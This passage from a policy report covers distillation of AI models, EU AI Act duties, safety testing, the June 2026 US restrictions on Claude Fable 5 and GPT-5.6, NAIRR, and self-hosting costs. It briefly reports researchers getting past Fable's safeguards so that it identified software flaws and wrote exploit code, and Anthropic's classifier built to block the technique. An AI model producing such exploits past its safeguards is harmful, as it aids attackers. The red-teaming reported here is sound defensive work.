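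Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that names the teacher models, synthetic data and AI feedback used in training and describes failures seen in realistic misuse tests. They would also rewrite Apache 2.0 for AI models and state explicitly whether people may distil from the outputs. They acknowledge that developers may report selectively and that documentation often gets lost as people modify and republish a model. Attaching a digitally signed card to each new version could help prevent that loss, but someone would still have to check that the contents were true.

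### Who is responsible under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company or institution that developed it. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are excused from most of the documentation, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

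This exemption ends if a model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The original Apertus 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six per weight for each token, so it falls below the threshold.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The guidelines also suggest that a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

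Neither the Act nor this test for modifiers creates a separate category for distilled models, so the answer depends on how someone made the student:

| Student | Approximate computing | Likely position of its developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 32B model, fine-tuned from Qwen | 2 × 10²¹ for the fine-tuning | Not a new provider, because the change is hundreds of times too small |
| The three small Apertus students together | 4.4 × 10²², including the teacher's stored probabilities | Probably no provider duties, because each is below 10²³ |
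| A 32B student trained from scratch on 1.7 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²³ | A provider, though with fewer duties if the licence is open |

The figure for DeepSeek's student is based on the assumptions that the student went through the 600,000 reasoning examples twice and that the examples were as long as R1's average answer to a competition problem. The Act's introductory text counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, which would add little in DeepSeek's case, but does not mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher. A student can therefore learn from a model above the systemic-risk threshold and remain well below it.

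The most common kind of distillation, a short fine-tuning run on a teacher's answers, thus leaves a gap. The base model's provider documented a different model, the teacher's provider may not know that the student exists, and the person who did the fine-tuning usually has no provider duties. The Act narrows this gap by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, and by applying separate rules to AI products for high-risk purposes, such as hiring, whatever model they use.

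### Evaluation duties a public funder could attach

A funder can close some of this gap by contract, at least for the teacher model it pays for. NIST lists a related agreement for government purchases, under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, evaluate models for a federal AI service. A funder can go further by making its last payment depend on the tests.

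**Tests before release.** Independent testers should get the weights, the training records and a version of the model without refusals. METR's experience suggests that the developer should have no veto over publication, and that testers should be free to say what it asked them to remove. The contract should also pay for a few typical student models, including one that shares the teacher's base model, because a hidden trait is most likely to show up there.

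**Published test sets.** If the funder publishes the questions and the grading software, anyone can repeat the tests on the teacher model and on their own student models. But future models may then be trained on the questions, which would make high scores less meaningful. The funder could publish one set after each release and keep a fresh one for the next model. It should not publish questions that would help someone make a biological weapon.

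*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends systems for reporting harm after release, since no policy can prevent every bad outcome. It also supports legal protection for outside evaluators. User reports matter more for an open-weight model than for a hosted service, because the owner of a hosted service can monitor requests. The team that receives these reports can warn people who have registered a student model.

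The direct costs are small compared with training:

| Duty | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Ten long simulated attacks, at AISI's $46 each for GLM-5.2 | $460 |
| Five 32B test students, at about $22,000 each | $110,000 |
| Training the teacher to be as dangerous as possible | up to $1 million |
| Two people to handle reports, at an assumed $200,000 each | $400,000 a year |

Training each test student takes about $12,000 of examples at R1's launch price and about 1,400 GPU hours at South Korea's price of $7 an hour. The total cost, about $1.5 million, is 1.5% of the ATOM Project's proposed annual budget and 5% of the yearly average of Ai2's award. This excludes salaries for the testers, who are scarce and whom AI companies also want to hire.

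Delay could be a bigger problem than any of this. If a public model is four months ahead of other open-weight models and spends three months in testing, start-ups get one month of its lead. Testers can save time by starting on unfinished versions during training, as long as they repeat the most important tests on the final weights. A model as small as Olmicro gives an attacker almost nothing new, and a full set of tests could cost more than training it, so the funder should scale the duties to a model's abilities.

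## Relying on proprietary access: the June 2026 restrictions on Claude and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. It also switched off Claude Mythos 5, which officials let some American organisations use again after two weeks. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies for 13 days. Customers learned that they could lose access to a proprietary model overnight. But proprietary access also let the government stop a model after its release, which nobody can do once the weights are published.

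### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released both Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a program that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

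The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that no provider could have obeyed the order more narrowly. People don't state their nationality when they open an account, they can easily disguise their location, and a foreign engineer may work in the provider's San Francisco office.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way past Fable's safeguards, which they used to get it to identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American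 interests, which may not reassure users in other countries.

The damage was probably limited, because Fable was three days old and few products could have depended on it yet. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working. The most exposed companies were those whose software adopts the latest model automatically, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out this risk. Even switching to Opus 4.8 could mean repeating tests and checking promises to customers about their data. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more harm.

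### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence without changing the rules for others. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order covered every foreign national, not just those from these countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

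Treating the use of a hosted model as an export was also new. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it lacks that authority now.

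Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether distillation could rescue the government's case. Officials might argue that access releases the technology, because foreign developers can distil Fable from its answers. The essay finds this doubtful because of how the regulations treat object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code, much as a distiller works back from answers. If courts accepted the argument anyway, a provider might need an export licence for any powerful model that foreigners could query.

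The regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated. According to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption, which would fit even better for weights that anyone can download. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

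### GPT-5.6 and the approved companies

Most of OpenAI's customers had to wait for GPT-5.6, though none lost a model they were already using. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when it began a limited preview on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 companies taking part.

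OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. OpenAI said the limits were a response to a request and that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". The request came two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to expect harsher treatment if it refused. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, after the Commerce Department cleared a wider rollout. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking with officials.

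The executive order also required a classified process for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Customers may therefore be unable to predict which future models the government will hold back. Lambert expected officials to apply similar limits to open-weight models, and predicted in July that within six months they would probably ban or indefinitely delay those clearly above the level of GPT-5.5. By early December they had not done so.

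### What stopping a service can achieve

While Fable was unavailable, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. When Fable returned, the classifier applied to every user, and the service now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. With an open-weight model, attackers could have kept using the old version.

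This protection inconveniences customers and reduces their privacy. The new classifier blocks harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. An organisation that can't let a supplier hold its records for that long would need a model it can run itself.

The suspension may have prevented little harm. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government gave no details of the danger in its letter to the company. If Anthropic is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Mayer Brown, however, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.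 The power to stop a service would matter much more if someone found a way to unlock an ability that no other available model had.

A service also has to keep intruders out. Lambert points out that outsiders got unauthorised access to Mythos even during its most restricted test, and argues that people have greatly exaggerated the security advantage of APIs. Still, a provider that discovers an intruder can close the account.

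### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense came to see a provider's continuing control over its models as a danger in itself. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June, Lawfare called the designation "legally dubious". A federal appeals court upheld it 2–1 on September 25, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

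The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

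If the Pentagon ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer could not alter or withdraw that copy, but the Pentagon would still have to check the model for hidden behaviour. The developer would also have no practical way to prevent the uses that Anthropic objected to. It could write restrictions into the licence, as BigScience did for BLOOM, but it could not see whether the military obeyed them.

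Users of open-weight models depend on a supplier for the next version. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, addresses this dependence following reports that China may restrict foreign access to its newest models. A public programme could protect users against such restrictions only if it kept producing new models.

### Subsidised access instead of a public model

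A government can also help researchers by paying for their computing or their use of existing models. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR, and that it will lead the work. The award pays for organisation, services and coordination, while public agencies and private partners provide the computers, data and models.

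Researchers can get open models and datasets directly through the NAIRR website, but NSF handles computing time and API access separately. Private contributions can be narrow, and they can stop. FedScoop reported that, at the pilot's launch, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and the effects of AI on society, and Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change. A 2026 presentation published by the Information Sciences Institute still lists OpenAI and Anthropic as providers but shows the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

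The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee approved its version 29–0 on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025), and senators from both parties have introduced another. Under both bills, NAIRR would offer computing, data, software and models, with a free tier. Eligible users would include American universities, non-profits, federal agencies and small businesses that have received federal funding. A start-up without federal money would not qualify unless officials added its category, whereas anyone can download published weights. The bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

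Neither bill addresses whether users may train on a model's outputs. The U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) would encourage researchers to open-source the software they develop with NAIRR resources, but does not require this or mention weights. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) encourages openness only for resources developed to run NAIRR itself. Permission to distil would therefore depend on each provider's terms, and most commercial providers forbid training competing models. A university with $1 million in credits could buy about six sets of 600,000 reasoning examples at GPT-5.6 Sol's price, but could not use them to train a rival model without OpenAI's consent.

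Subsidised computing is more useful to distillers than subsidised API access. A researcher with NAIRR computing time can run an open-weight model whose licence permits distillation, collect its full token probabilities and train a student model on them. NAIRR could therefore complement a public open-weight model, even though subsidised API access competes with one.

### When running an open model costs less

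Suppose an organisation would pay $300,000 a year to run an open model, and a service charges $3 per million tokens. The two cost the same when:

$$\text{tokens per year} = \frac{\$300{,}000}{\$3 \text{ per million tokens}} = 100 \text{ billion}$$

Running the model itself saves the organisation money only above 100 billion tokens. The $3 is an average over input and output tokens. With four input tokens for every output token, GPT-5.6 would cost an average of $2 per million tokens for Luna (the cheapest version), $5 for Terra and $10 for Sol.

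The organisation also needs enough computing capacity. At South Korea's rental price of $7 per GPU hour, $300,000 pays for nearly five B200 GPUs for a year. To process 100 billion tokens in that year, these GPUs would have to handle about 3,200 tokens per second, running nonstop. If staff used the model only 40 hours a week, the same work would require more than four times that speed.

Other costs and risks change the break-even point:

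| Change to the example | Yearly cost to recover | Service price avoided, per million tokens | Break-even, tokens per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $3.00 | 100 billion |
| Add one engineer at $200,000 | $500,000 | $3.00 | 167 billion |
| Send 35% of the work to the service anyway | $300,000 | $1.95 | 154 billion |
| Add the engineer and send 35% to the service | $500,000 | $1.95 | 256 billion |
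| Avoid an expected $38,000 a year in losses from service outages | $262,000 | $3.00 | 87 billion |
| Compare with a company that hosts Ergo | $300,000 | $1.40 | 214 billion |

Ergo failed 35% of Amazon's private coding tasks. Without an automatic check for such failures, a weaker model could cost more than it saves, no matter how many tasks it handles.

The outage figure assumes that a 19-day loss of service happens once every ten years and costs $20,000 a day. Even then, the break-even point falls by only 13%. An organisation that could switch to an older model, as Fable's customers could, would lose less. The risk of a shutdown therefore gives most organisations little financial reason to run their own model, though a hospital or an army might consider an interruption much more serious.

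Running an open model can be more or less secure than using a proprietary one. An organisation that runs its own model keeps its data from the supplier, but it has to protect the servers, install patches and build any filters it needs. A small team may do this worse than a large provider. Renting an open model from a commercial host avoids most of that work, but the host can see the data, as any provider can.

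A university laboratory that uses 1 billion tokens a year would pay the service $3,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $300,000 on its own system. A hundred such laboratories sharing one system would break even. If NAIRR hosted a public model for them, they could also collect its token probabilities.
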